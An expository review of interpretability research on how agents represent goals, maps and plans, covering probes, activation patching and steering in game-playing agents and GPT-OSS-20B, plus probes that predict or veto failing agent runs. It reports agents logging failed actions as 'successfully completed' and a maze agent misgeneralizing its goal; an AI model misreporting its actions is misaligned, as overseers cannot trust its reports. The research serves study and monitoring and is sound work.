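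An agent that doesn't pursue coins can therefore still have a coin detector, even one that raises its predicted chance of success. Whether the agent learns to pursue coins depends on its training. Langosco and colleagues found that putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) confirms the original result and reports that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find it anywhere in the level.

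### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero, DeepMind's system for chess, Go and shogi, learned by playing against itself, without human games. Its network takes a position and outputs a value, which is the expected result of the game, and a probability for each move. A separate search uses both to look ahead. Since the value is already an output, researchers can read it without a probe, but they still need a way to work out what it depends on.

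In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues looked for human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network. They took most of their labels from Stockfish, a conventional chess program with hand-written formulas for things like king safety, threats and mobility (how freely the pieces can move). They added 116 specific concepts, such as forks and pins, and calculated every concept for positions from 100,000 human games.

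They trained a separate linear probe for each concept, at each layer and at many stages of training, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. For concepts with a numerical score, they measured success by r², the share of the variation that the probe accounts for:

r² = 1 − (squared error of the probe) / (squared error of always guessing the average)

If a probe for mobility has an average squared error of 2, and always guessing the average mobility gives an average squared error of 10, the probe's r² is 0.8.

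One control trained the same kind of probe directly on the board, and another used random numbers as the target. The first is a little too easy to beat, because the board input has only 7,616 numbers and a layer has 16,384 activations, so even an untrained network gives the probe more inputs. But McGrath and colleagues followed the probes throughout training, starting from random weights, so they could see what training added.

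Probes could predict many concepts more accurately from the network's layers than from the board. Many of these concepts emerged at about the same point early in training, when the network's choice of moves was also changing rapidly. A second training run developed in much the same way.

McGrath and colleagues predicted the network's value estimate from human chess concepts at each stage of training to see what it depended on. Early on, material (which pieces each side has) was the main predictor, and king safety and mobility became important only later. These results don't show how the network computes the value. A player with more pieces often has more mobility too, so a regression can shift weight from one concept to the other without predicting much worse. McGrath and colleagues say that their probes measure correlation, not causation.

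Probes trained on human labels also miss any concept that people don't have. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes a search for such concepts in AlphaZero. The researchers looked for sparse directions in its activations and kept those they could teach to another AI agent and that seemed new to human play. Four leading grandmasters then studied positions that illustrated the concepts, to test whether people could learn and apply them.

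### A map inside a language model

Arghal and colleagues studied a very different agent, the language model GPT-OSS-20B, on grids that ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 and from open floors to mazes. The share of moves that followed a shortest route fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest, and from 100% on open floors to 66.6% in mazes. Rotating or reflecting the grid made no significant difference, and neither did swapping the start and the goal. So unlike the CoinRun agent, the model didn't simply head for the same side every time.

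Their main probe had two layers and used activations from just before the model began its written reasoning. It identified about 70% of cells correctly, far more than the linear probe described earlier. Arghal and colleagues conclude that the model encodes the map non-linearly, but the linear probe would probably have failed anyway. It received the activations and a cell's coordinates as inputs and could only add up their contributions. On any one grid, it could only divide the board into a few straight-edged regions, one for each kind of cell, so it could not reproduce scattered walls even if the activations contained a perfect map. A fairer test would train a separate linear probe for each cell.

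The two-layer probe recognised walls less reliably than it recognised the goal. The accuracy of the map fell from 75% before the model reasoned to 60% afterwards. A decoder's accuracy at predicting the next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%, but longer plans became harder to decode. The decoder predicted the first five moves correctly 7.3% of the time from activations before reasoning and less often from activations after it, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. This could mean that reasoning replaces a broad picture of the grid with a decision about the next step. But the probes covered only three positions in the text, and the model can still use the grid in the prompt when it chooses a move.

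Arghal and colleagues then used the map to examine the model's mistakes. At each step they took the likeliest cell for the agent and the likeliest cell for the goal, worked out the shortest routes on the decoded map, and checked whether the model's move followed one. On average, 82.5% of moves were optimal on the decoded map and 86.9% on the true one. Of the moves that were mistakes on the true map, 57.9% were optimal on the decoded map. For 1,000 moves, these averages give roughly:

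| | Optimal on the true map | Mistake on the true map | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal on the decoded map | 749 | 76 | 825 |
| Not optimal on the decoded map | 120 | 55 | 175 |
| Total | 869 | 131 | 1,000 |

(The paper also puts the share of moves that were optimal on both maps at 83.9%, which is impossible if only 82.5% were optimal on the decoded one.)

The 76 moves suggest that the model was pursuing the goal with a faulty map of the grid. Suppose the goal is four squares to the right of the agent, in the same row. Only a move to the right is optimal, so a move up is a mistake. But if the decoded map puts the goal one row higher, a move up is also optimal on that map, because it brings the agent closer to where the model represents the goal. A model without a goal would make mistakes too, but we would not expect them to match the errors in its map.

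However, the table also shows 120 correct moves that looked wrong on the decoded map, which is more than the number of mistakes that the map explained. If the model were acting on this map, its moves should fit it better than they fit the true map. The probe must therefore be missing or distorting some of the information that the model uses.

The blurred maps are part of the problem. Taking the most likely cell reduces a patch of possible goals to a single point, which may be off by a square or two. As the example shows, an error of one row can make a mistaken move look sensible, so some of the 76 matches may come from probe errors. The model and the probe also both do worse on large grids, so their errors could coincide without one causing the other.

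Arghal and colleagues tried to allow for the blur in the decoded maps by considering the 3, 5 or 10 likeliest positions for the agent and the goal. The model's moves then fitted the decoded maps better than the true map, which they interpret as planning under uncertainty about where things are. But more candidate positions generally make more moves count as optimal, so the score would probably rise even if the extra positions carried no information about the model. A better comparison would blur the true map by the same amount, or shift the true goal at random by the probe's typical error, and count how many of the model's mistakes that explains. They report no such baseline.

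A faulty picture of the grid also explains mistakes least well in mazes, where the model makes the most. On fairly open grids, 88.4% of mistakes would have been optimal on the decoded map, compared with only 37.4% in mazes. Routes through a maze depend on the walls, which the probe decodes poorly. The explanation is plausible for many errors on open grids, but the evidence for it in mazes is weak.

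### Expected reward without a value output

GPT-OSS-20B has no value output like AlphaZero's, but it might still represent expected reward. In these grids, only reaching the goal quickly matters, so a position's value depends on its distance from the goal. Arghal and colleagues trained probes to predict this distance. Before the model reasoned, a two-layer probe was wrong by 3.16 steps on average, with an r² of 0.40. After reasoning, the average error fell to 2.67 steps, although r² also fell slightly, to 0.36.

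These probes detect something related to distance, but it may not be an estimate of value. Routes are usually longer on larger grids, so a probe could do fairly well by detecting grid size. The researchers don't report a control for this. A simple one would be to compare positions at different distances on the same grid.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, tried to infer the values from the model's choices. They used the same model on a single 9-by-9 grid, where it had to collect a key to get through a locked door. Their method, inverse reinforcement learning, assumes that an agent tends to move to states it values more highly, and searches for the values that best explain its moves. They defined the value of a state as a weighted sum of the activations recorded there, and the probability of an action as:

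P(action) = e^(value of the state it leads to) / sum of the same term over all four actions

If moving left leads to a state with value 1 and the other three moves lead to states with value 0, the probability of moving left is 2.72 / (2.72 + 3) = 48%.

On states held out from the fit, the inferred values predicted 45.2% of the model's moves after reasoning, but only 29.2% of its moves when the researchers forced it to answer without reasoning. Random guessing would get 25%, and always guessing the most common move might do better, since the model strongly favoured some directions without reasoning. The values inferred before reasoning are little evidence of a preference.

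As a control, Okcu and colleagues fitted the values to the moves of a perfect planner. In a separate four-room layout, this raised accuracy from 45.4% to 96.0%. They conclude that the activations contain a clearer ordering of good and bad moves than the model's behaviour shows.

The fit could also have created that ordering. The main grid has only 142 possible states, while the activations at each layer supply 8,640 numbers. If the activations differ between states, a weighted sum can assign almost any value to each state, including values copied from the planner. The held-out states offer limited protection, because they may share neighbours with states used in the fit. A control task like Hewitt and Liang's would help, with a planner aiming for an arbitrary cell unrelated to the task. If the fit worked equally well for that cell, the result would show only that the activations identify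 the model's location.

### The gap between belief and action

Okcu and colleagues inferred these values so that they could ask whether the model's moves made sense given what it represented. They use "belief" for the probabilities that their probes assign to each possible state of the grid, based on the agent's position and whether it has the key and the door is open. The belief-action gap is then:

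gap = expected value of the best action − expected value of the action taken

Both expected values are averages over the states in the belief. Suppose the probes give an 80% chance that the agent is in cell A and 20% that it is in cell B. In A, moving left leads to a state worth 1 and moving up to a state worth 0. In B, moving left leads to a state worth 0 and moving up to a state worth 2. The expected value of moving left is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, and that of moving up is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. If the model moves up, the gap is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4.

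Even with its best choice, the model gets less than it could because it can't be sure whether it is in A or B. If it knew, it would move left in A and up in B, for an average of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2, which is 0.4 more than it can get without knowing.

Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 afterwards, but the belief became less precise. On held-out states, the probe's best guess was within one square of the agent's true position 95.5% of the time before reasoning and 60.8% afterwards. The value of knowing the state rose from 0.214 to 0.314. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes the model's actions more consistent with its beliefs without making its beliefs about the grid more precise.

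That may be true, but the measure could produce a smaller gap by itself. A vaguer belief averages over more states, which tends to bring the four actions' expected values closer together, so any action will seem closer in value to the best one. The researchers also fitted the values separately before and after reasoning. The later values predict the model's moves better, so those moves will tend to score higher under them. Using one set of values for both measurements would remove the second problem.

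Asking the model directly gives simpler evidence. In three cases where it tried to walk into a wall, Okcu and colleagues showed it the same grid and asked whether that direction was blocked, and it correctly said yes. A faulty picture of the grid therefore doesn't seem to explain these mistakes, unlike the mistakes that matched the maps Arghal and colleagues decoded. However, three cases are very few, and a direct question may lead the model to retrieve information it didn't use when choosing the move.

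They used similar questions to follow the model's reasoning. They interrupted it at many points, made it choose a move, and recorded the probability of each option. The preferred move changed six times on average before settling, typically about halfway through the reasoning. On a smaller set of decisions, they also asked six questions about the grid at each interruption. The preferred move changed 682 times, but an answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right in only 14 of these cases. In 161 cases, the model switched from an optimal move to a worse one, and all six answers stayed correct in 66 of them. The questions cover only the adjacent walls, the key and the door, so the model could still have been wrong about the route.

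Finally, they found that a probe could predict how settled the model's choice was from the activations near the end of an interrupted passage of reasoning. Its predictions correlated at 0.77 with the actual measure, compared with 0.64 for a baseline that used the length of the reasoning. But when they added a direction associated with a particular move to these activations, the model switched to that move only 3.6% of the time, no more often than with a random direction of the same size.

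## Changing a goal inside an agent

Okcu and colleagues added a move's direction to the activations of GPT-OSS-20B to try to change a single move. Changing a goal is a harder test. If an internal variable represents the goal, changing its value should make the agent pursue a different outcome, and still pursue it competently. For example, if a delivery robot stops going to room 12 after an edit, the edit may simply have broken it. If the robot instead takes a sensible route to room 15 and gets around an obstacle on the way, the edit has probably changed its goal.

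### Patching and steering

Activation patching copies activations from one run of a network into another:

1. Choose two inputs that differ in the variable of interest, such as the same maze with the exit in two places.
2. Run the network on the first input and save its activations.
3. Run it on the second input, but replace some of the activations with the saved ones and let the later layers continue as usual.
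4. Check whether the agent acts as though the exit were where the first input has it.

Steering adds a direction to the activations instead:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the list of activations, v is a direction, often taken from a probe, and α sets how hard to push. A fixed α pushes just as hard when the activations already point the right way. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* therefore adds only enough to raise the probe's reading to a target t. If v has length 1, the edit is:

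h′ = h + v × max(0, t − h·v)

Suppose h is (2, 1) and v is (0.6, 0.8), so the reading h·v is 2. For a target of 5, the edit adds 3v to h and gives (3.8, 3.4), which has a reading of 5. If the reading were already 6, the edit would leave h unchanged.

A large enough edit in any direction can change what an agent does, so researchers also try edits of the same size in random directions. They make the same edit in other places, where it should have a different effect or none. They also check that the agent can still do its task, since an edit that impairs the agent would change its behaviour too.

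### Editing the board in Othello-GPT

The best-known edits of this kind changed a model's representation of a game board rather than a goal. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on transcripts of Othello games. Players take turns placing black and white discs, and each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, which flips the trapped discs to the player's color. The model received only the names of the squares played. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training.

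Probes with a hidden layer could classify each square as black, white or empty with an error as low as 1.7%, compared with about 26% on an untrained copy of the network. Li and colleagues then chose a square, such as one with a white disc, and adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe classified it as black. They had to repeat the edit in several successive layers because each layer also takes in information from earlier in the transcript, where the activations still encode the old board.

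To score an edit, the researchers compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. If there are eight legal moves and the model's top eight predictions include seven of them, that counts as two errors, one for the missing legal move and one for the illegal move predicted instead. Over 1,000 edits, the average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the edit. On another 1,000 boards that legal play could never produce, the average was 0.06, compared with 2.59. A low score also shows that the edit did not merely confuse the model, because a confused model's predictions would not fit the new board.

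Linear probes had done badly, with errors above 20%, because they were trained to classify discs as black or white. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the model represents discs as "mine" and "yours", so the colour that counts as "mine" changes with every move. With these labels, a linear probe was up to 99.6% accurate. Adding the probe's direction at each layer then worked as well as the original edit, with an average of 0.10 errors. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game and concluded that all of them learned the layout of the board.

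Editing Othello-GPT's representation of the board makes the model predict legal moves for a different board, but it does not change a goal. The model learned from random legal moves, so nothing in its training favoured winning, and a player trying to lose would need to know the same board as one trying to win. To change a goal, an edit would have to keep the represented board the same and change which legal moves the model prefers.

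The same limit applies to similar work on video games. Zhang's *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* studied two networks that simulate the Atari games Breakout and Pong. Probes could read object positions and the score, and shifting the activations along the probes' directions changed the networks' predictions. But these networks simulate a game for an agent to train in, so the edits changed the state of the simulated game rather than an agent's goal.

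### The cheese in the maze

A maze-solving agent comes closer to having a goal that researchers can edit. Langosco and colleagues had trained it to reach a piece of cheese, which in training was always in the 5-by-5 area at the top right of the maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) investigated what determined the agent's choice and whether they could change that choice by intervening inside the network.

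In 5,239 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner split at some point, the agent reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. A regression on three distances predicted the agent's choice with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The agent was more likely to go for cheese that was near the corner or near the fork in the route, so the goal it pursued depended partly on the maze.

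Mini and colleagues also argue that cheese attracts the agent more when it looks close, even if the path to it is long. The evidence for this is weaker. The distance from the cheese to the corner alone gives 77.3% accuracy. Adding the number of steps from the fork to the cheese raises this to 81.7%, adding the straight-line distance instead raises it to 81.9%, and adding both raises it to 82.4%. The two added distances carry nearly the same information, so it is hard to tell which one the agent responds to.

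To find where the network represents the cheese's location, the researchers looked at a layer about halfway through it. This layer has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 map of activations that roughly matches the layout of the maze. In 11 of the channels, the activation was high wherever the cheese was. The researchers picked these channels by eye, then tested them by patching.

In 200 mazes, the researchers replaced the activations of the 11 channels with those from another maze. The agent's preferred move at the fork changed 40% of the time when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but only 11% of the time when it was in the same place, even though the walls were different. The channels therefore affect the agent mainly, but not entirely, through the position of the cheese.

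A second test gave a weaker result. Mini and colleagues measured how much patching changed the probabilities of the agent's moves, averaged over every open square in 30 mazes:

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The cheese channels have a larger effect than random channels, and only their effect grows when the cheese moves. But 70% of their effect remains when the cheese does not move. The average also includes squares in corridors, where the agent has little to decide, and including them may hide larger changes at the forks.

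In the most striking edit, the researchers removed the cheese from the maze and set a single activation in channel 55 to 5.5, out of 32,768 activations in the layer. The agent often went to the part of the maze that matched the position of the edited activation. Setting an activation at another position in the same channel to 5.5 sent the agent somewhere else, which would not happen if the edit only disturbed the network.

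To measure how well this worked, they multiplied the probabilities of all the moves on the shortest path to the chosen square and adjusted for the path's length:

score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

If three moves have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, their product is 0.36 and the score is its cube root, 0.71. In 13-by-13 mazes, editing channel 55 gave an average score of 0.647, and a smaller edit to all 11 channels gave 0.695. These scores are not success rates, because a score of 0.647 on a ten-step path means the agent has about a 1.3% chance of making every move correctly, and it may still arrive after a detour.

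The edit raised the score at every distance from the agent's usual route to the top-right corner, but squares far from that route remained hard to reach. Putting real cheese on a square worked better than any edit, so other parts of the network must also represent the cheese's position.

Mini and colleagues also tried steering the agent with differences in activations between runs. They took the activations from a maze with cheese and subtracted the activations from the same maze without it to get a "cheese vector". Subtracting this vector made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the top-right corner drew the agent to the corner, but subtracting it had no effect. If these vectors simply controlled how strongly the agent pursued each goal, both adding and subtracting them should change its behavior.

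In most of the examples tested, subtracting the cheese vector had the same effect as hiding the cheese. A vector from one maze also worked in another, but only if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the first maze. The vector therefore seems to represent the presence of cheese at a particular location rather than the goal of reaching it.

The channels mark a place that the agent tends to approach, and editing them sends it competently to a new place, so they meet a reasonable definition of a goal representation. But an agent that always looks for cheese would also change course if an edit changed where it detected the cheese. Nobody has edited this agent to seek a different kind of object. The researchers also didn't find what makes it choose between the cheese and the corner. When they patched in the channels' activations from a maze with the cheese far from the corner,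 the agent often ignored the new position and went to the corner, just as it often ignores real cheese in that position.

### Looking for goals in Craftax

*Searching for Goals* describes an attempt to edit goals in an agent that has many possible ones. The agent played Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft in which the player survives, fights monsters, gathers materials and makes tools. It was a transformer with about 5 million weights that could use its recent observations as well as the current one.

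The researchers trained linear probes to predict which of several intermediate goals the agent was pursuing. The probes were accurate, but so were linear probes trained on the raw observation, because what the agent can see and is carrying often makes the next useful task obvious. Steering with the probes' directions did not make the agent pursue other goals.

*Searching for Goals* concludes that the agent doesn't appear to represent explicit goals. The steering result supports this, but the probing result is weak evidence either way. When the answer can already be predicted from the observation, a probe on the activations can hardly do better, even if the agent does represent its goal. A fairer test would use pairs of moments with the same observation, after which the agent did different things, as in the matched pairs for the delivery robot.

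Editing the weights worked better. The researchers trained copies of the agent for another 50 million steps on a different reward, such as one given only for killing cows, and penalized changes to the weights. They then copied the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Copying 500 to 50,000 of the 5 million weights was enough for the original agent to match the retrained copy at the new task.

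This result is weaker than redirecting the maze agent, because each new goal needed its own reward and training. The penalty may also explain why so few weights were enough, since it was there to keep the changes small. *Searching for Goals* suggests that the copied weights strengthen habits the agent already had, such as attacking a nearby cow. It found no shared set of weights that could direct the agent toward any chosen goal.

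### Plans in Sokoban

In the Sokoban agents, researchers can edit a plan, which is more complex than a position. Bush and colleagues had decoded their agent's planned route and box pushes. To test whether the agent used this plan, they built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent, and another 200 with a short and a long route for one of the boxes. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route.

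At every step, they added the probe's direction for "never" to the squares on the short route. At the start of the long route, they added the direction for the first move along it until the agent made that move. An edit counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route, so an edit that left it unable to play would fail. They repeated the test with random directions of similar size:

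| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, probe directions | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random directions | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe directions | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random directions | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random directions did surprisingly well, perhaps because almost any disturbance on the short route can make the agent avoid it. Their results varied widely between sets. Without this control, the 56.2% for boxes in the first layer would look more impressive than it is. The results in the third layer are much harder to explain as the effect of a general disturbance.

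*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* tested a similar agent on ordinary difficult levels and tried to change individual moves. The study compared how well each probe could read a variable (its F1 score, out of 100) with how often editing that variable changed the agent's action as intended:

| Variable | F1 | Edits that worked | At least one of three alternatives worked |
|---|---|---|---|
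| Direction in which a box will move | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction in which the agent will move | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The last column looks better mainly because it allows three attempts. If each attempt to change the agent's direction works 7.1% of the time, at least one of three independent attempts will work 19.8% of the time, close to the 20.7% in the table.

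The next target is the variable most like a goal, and editing it worked least often. The next box was easier for a probe to read than the agent's direction but slightly harder to change, so a probe's accuracy on a variable is a poor guide to whether editing that variable will work.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) later found that this agent stores much of its plan in individual channels. For example, a high activation at one square of a "right" channel means that the agent will push a box to the right from that square. The network starts these paths at the boxes and the targets and extends them one square at a time until they meet. Negative activations at obstacles spread back along a path and erase it, so another route can replace it.

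Of the network's 96 channels, 59 hold parts of paths. Erasing what these channels had stored from earlier steps cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%, while erasing a random 37 of the path channels cut it by 41.3%. The path channels' larger effect is therefore not just due to there being more of them.

Editing channels directly also worked better than using the probes. With three attempts allowed, edits to the channels for the agent's own movement worked 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for the probe. For box movements, the figures were 86.3% and 82.5%. The highest score, 99.7%, came from editing the channels that pass the chosen action to the output. Editing those is almost the same as choosing the move for the agent, so a high score doesn't show that the edited variable represents a goal or even a plan.

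A plan is a sequence of moves, while a goal is the outcome the moves are meant to achieve. All of these edits changed how the agent played, but it was still pushing boxes onto targets. In the 2024 study, when the researchers forced a worse plan on the agent and then stopped, it usually found a better plan and switched to it. We would expect this if the edit had changed the plan but not the goal.

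Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the agent has learned an objective slightly different from its reward. In training, the agent lost 0.1 points for each step, but its path activations don't get weaker as a path gets longer. The agent tends to choose short routes because they connect first, and the researchers used this to make it take a longer one. This is good evidence about how the agent chooses between routes, but it doesn't show that anyone can give the agent a different goal, because both routes end at a target. A more direct test would be to edit the channels that mark the targets and see whether the agent pushes a box onto an ordinary square.

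### Why an edit can fail

Arghal and colleagues could change GPT-OSS-20B's moves only by patching every layer at once, even though a probe could decode the goal's approximate position from a single layer. They tested pairs of 7-by-7 grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal, keeping only pairs where the two grids had no correct move in common and the model chose a correct move in each. They patched one of three layers at a time, at the text of the whole grid, at only the changed cells, or at points just before or after the model's reasoning. The model's move did not change in any of the 456 runs.

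Patching every layer worked only at the text of the grid or at the last position before the answer, and neither result helps much in locating a goal. Replacing every layer's activations for the grid is nearly the same as giving the model the other grid. Replacing every layer's activations at the last position copies the finished decision, so the model has to give the other run's answer. As a control, the researchers patched between grids that called for the same move, and the move stayed the same in all 144 runs, so the patches don't seem to damage the model.

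The single-layer edits probably failed in part because the model has other copies of the information, just as removing one cat neuron may do little if many neurons detect cats. A transformer can also attend to the prompt, which still gives the goal's old location. Li and colleagues avoided this problem in Othello-GPT by repeating their edit in successive layers.

A probe can also read a copy of a signal that the network doesn't use. Suppose one neuron controls the agent's turn and 99 others always have the same activation but affect nothing. A probe that weights all 100 neurons equally can read the turn perfectly. But if researchers push the activations along that probe's direction, the neuron that controls the turn moves by only a tenth of the length of the push. Taufeeque and colleagues similarly attribute the weaker results of the Sokoban probes to the probes putting some of their weight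 on channels that merely correlate with the plan. A stronger push would move the controlling neuron further, but it would also move the other 99 further, and in the 2024 study strong edits could make the agent act at random.

An edit may also be incomplete. In that study, the researchers changed the plan only at the square the box or the agent currently occupied. The activations for the surrounding squares still represented the old route, and the researchers suggest that this contradiction may explain why the agent sometimes malfunctioned or returned to its original plan. Bush and colleagues edited the whole short route and the start of the long one, although their levels were also simpler.

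## Predicting success or failure from hidden states

Even if nobody can edit an agent's goal, its activations might show that a run is going wrong, and someone could then stop it before it wastes hours of computing. Researchers have therefore trained probes to predict success and failure from the hidden states of language models. A hidden state is the list of activations in one layer at one position in the text.

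These probes answer three different questions. For an agent that is fixing a bug in a program, they would be:

- Did the last action work? The agent tried to edit a file, and the file either changed or didn't.
- Is this answer correct? The agent has written a fix, and the fix either removes the bug or doesn't.
- Will this run succeed? The agent may have only opened the first file, so the outcome is still open.

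Predicting whether a whole run will succeed is the hardest of these, because an agent can start a task in much the same way twice and succeed only once.

### Did the last action work?

Actions can fail without an error message. For example, an agent may tap a button on a phone, miss, and write in its notes that the step succeeded. *Claim Laundering* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) studied how such notes affect decision models, which are fast models that choose an agent's next step from a fixed list of options. The model's input contains the goal, the agent's notes and the current screen. In one case, the goal was to turn on Wi-Fi and the notes included "successfully completed", but the screen listed the Wi-Fi switch as off. The decision model gave "stop" a probability of 0.65.

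The researchers built 6,175 such inputs from phone tasks, household tasks in the text game ALFWorld, and shopping tasks in the simulated store WebShop. From each starting point, they made matched versions that differed in whether the action had worked and what the notes contained. When a failed action was marked as successful in the notes, the four models tested in all three settings stopped, moved on or bought the product in 53–100% of cases.

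They then trained linear probes on the hidden states of the three models whose weights were available. The fairest test uses only inputs whose notes report success, so that the notes give nothing away. The AUROCs, where 0.5 is chance, were:

| | Model's own output | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Phones | 0.51–0.61 | 0.74–0.79 |
| Household tasks | 0.72–0.96 | 1.00 |
| Shopping | 0.53–0.65 | 1.00 |

The perfect scores are weaker evidence than the phone result, because a simple classifier trained on the text also scored 1.00 in both ALFWorld and WebShop. In ALFWorld, a failed action always produces the message "Nothing happens." Across all the phone inputs, the text classifier scored only 0.59, while the probes scored 0.77 to 0.80 on apps they had not seen in training. However, the researchers created the phone failures by showing the screen from before the final action, so a probe could get some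 of its accuracy by learning what the last screen of a task tends to look like.

In the matched versions, each starting point has one success and one failure with the same goal and notes, so a probe that recognised only the task would score exactly 0.5, no better than chance.

Activation patching suggests why the models' outputs don't reflect this information. In a decision model with 32 layers, copying the hidden state at layer 24 from a matched phone input transferred more than 60% of the screen's effect on the decision, but only 25% of the false success note's effect. By layer 30, the figure for the note had risen to 62%. The notes therefore have most of their influence late in the network, after the evidence from the screen.

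Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues also used the probe to veto decisions in working agents, after making 30% of actions fail silently. The share of tasks completed was:

| | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| No veto | 42.5% | 8.5% |
| Random vetoes, about as often | 58.2% | 4.5% |
| Probe trained on constructed inputs | 58.2% | 2.5% |
| Probe trained on the agent's own runs | 61.2% | 13.5% |

In ALFWorld, random vetoes did almost as well as the probe, because about 80% of the steps it checked had failed and trying again was nearly always right. In WebShop, the gain depended on vetoing the right purchases. The probe trained on constructed inputs was nearly perfect in offline tests, but in the live shopping agent it vetoed 95% of purchases. A few hundred examples from the agent's own runs fixed this.

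### Is this answer correct?

Reasoning models write out their working at length before they answer. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) cites published probes that predict whether the answer will be correct, with AUROCs from 0.79 to 0.95. Some use only the first four tokens (words or pieces of words).

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for the activations that indicate whether an answer is correct. They trained a two-layer probe to predict the reward, which was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Then they removed the probe's inputs, starting with those with the smallest weights. The AUROC barely changed even when less than 1% of the inputs remained. They named the remaining inputs "value neurons", after brain cells that respond to how valuable something is.

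Before the model had written anything, probes on these value neurons had an average AUROC of 0.67 across four models and two sets of questions. This is modest, since question length alone scored 0.62. For the smallest model, question length did better than the value neurons on both sets (0.77 against 0.71, and 0.65 against 0.63). At the end of the answer, on another set of questions, the probes' AUROC was mostly above 0.8.

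A probe applied before the first token can't distinguish one attempt at a question from another. The hidden state at that point is the same every time the model receives the question, so the probe can only estimate how hard the question is for the model.

Xu and colleagues ablated the top 1% of value neurons, one layer at a time, by setting them to zero, and tested the model on 500 maths problems. Accuracy fell from 75.2% to between 1.2% and 37.0%, depending on the layer, while ablating a random 1% never lowered it by more than 1.8 points. Accuracy on two tests of factual recall changed by less than four points.

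These neurons clearly matter for solving maths problems, but that doesn't show that they encode estimates of value. A model could lose its estimate of its chances of success and still do arithmetic, so the damage suggests that the same neurons also carry other information. Factual questions also have short answers, so errors have less room to build up than in a long calculation. Xu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and name unusually large activations as a possible confound, although directly removing the largest activations did little harm in the one layer they tested.

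The word "neuron" is also loose here, because it refers to coordinates of the transformer's residual stream, the running total of its layers' outputs. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that these coordinates have no particular reason to line up with concepts. The work supports the claim that a small set of coordinates is enough to predict correctness moderately well, but it doesn't establish that the model has neurons dedicated to value.

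A second result in the same paper is more informative about individual attempts. Xu and colleagues stopped the model after each paragraph and sampled several continuations. If three of ten continuations sampled before a paragraph reach the right answer, and eight of ten sampled after it do, the paragraph has raised the chance of success by 0.5. They trained a probe to predict these changes and named the inputs it relied on "dopamine neurons". For large changes, the probe's predictions had an average correlation of only 0.28 with the actual changes across the layers of one model.

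Even so, the probe helped to choose between candidate paragraphs. At each step, the model wrote four candidates and the probe picked one. Averaged over three models, accuracy on the maths problems was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% for picking at random. All four candidates were for the same problem, so recognising hard problems could not have helped the probe. The researchers used the best layer for each model, which may overstate the benefit, but a probe trained on these problems also raised accuracy on an easier set from 90.7% to 94.4%.

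### Will this run succeed?

Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*, trained probes to predict an agent's failure early enough to stop the run. Three small language models attempted 100 tasks in TextCraft, a text game about crafting items, eight times each, and 200 WebShop tasks four times each. A linear probe used the hidden state at the end of each of the agent's first six actions. The researchers tested it only on tasks excluded from its training data.

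After a single action in TextCraft, the AUROC was 0.86 for one model and 0.81 for another. In WebShop, the AUROC for one model rose from 0.591 after the first action to 0.896 after the third.

Ruan and colleagues used the probe to stop a run if its score crossed a threshold at any of the six checks. Each check will wrongly stop some runs that would have succeeded. If two checks each let through 98% of these good runs, together they let through 98% if they stop the same ones and 96% if they stop different ones. The researchers therefore chose the six thresholds together, aiming for 90% of the good runs to pass all six checks. In the best case, this saved 60.2% of the tokens, compared with 40.1% for the best single check.

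A probe on the hidden states also outperformed a monitor that used only visible behaviour. In one TextCraft test with a target of 95% survival, the savings were 42.2% with the probe and 24.8% with the monitor. The monitor used features such as the length of the text, the model's confidence and the number of error messages, but not the wording of the task, which affects the hidden states. The probe may therefore have done better partly by detecting which tasks were harder.

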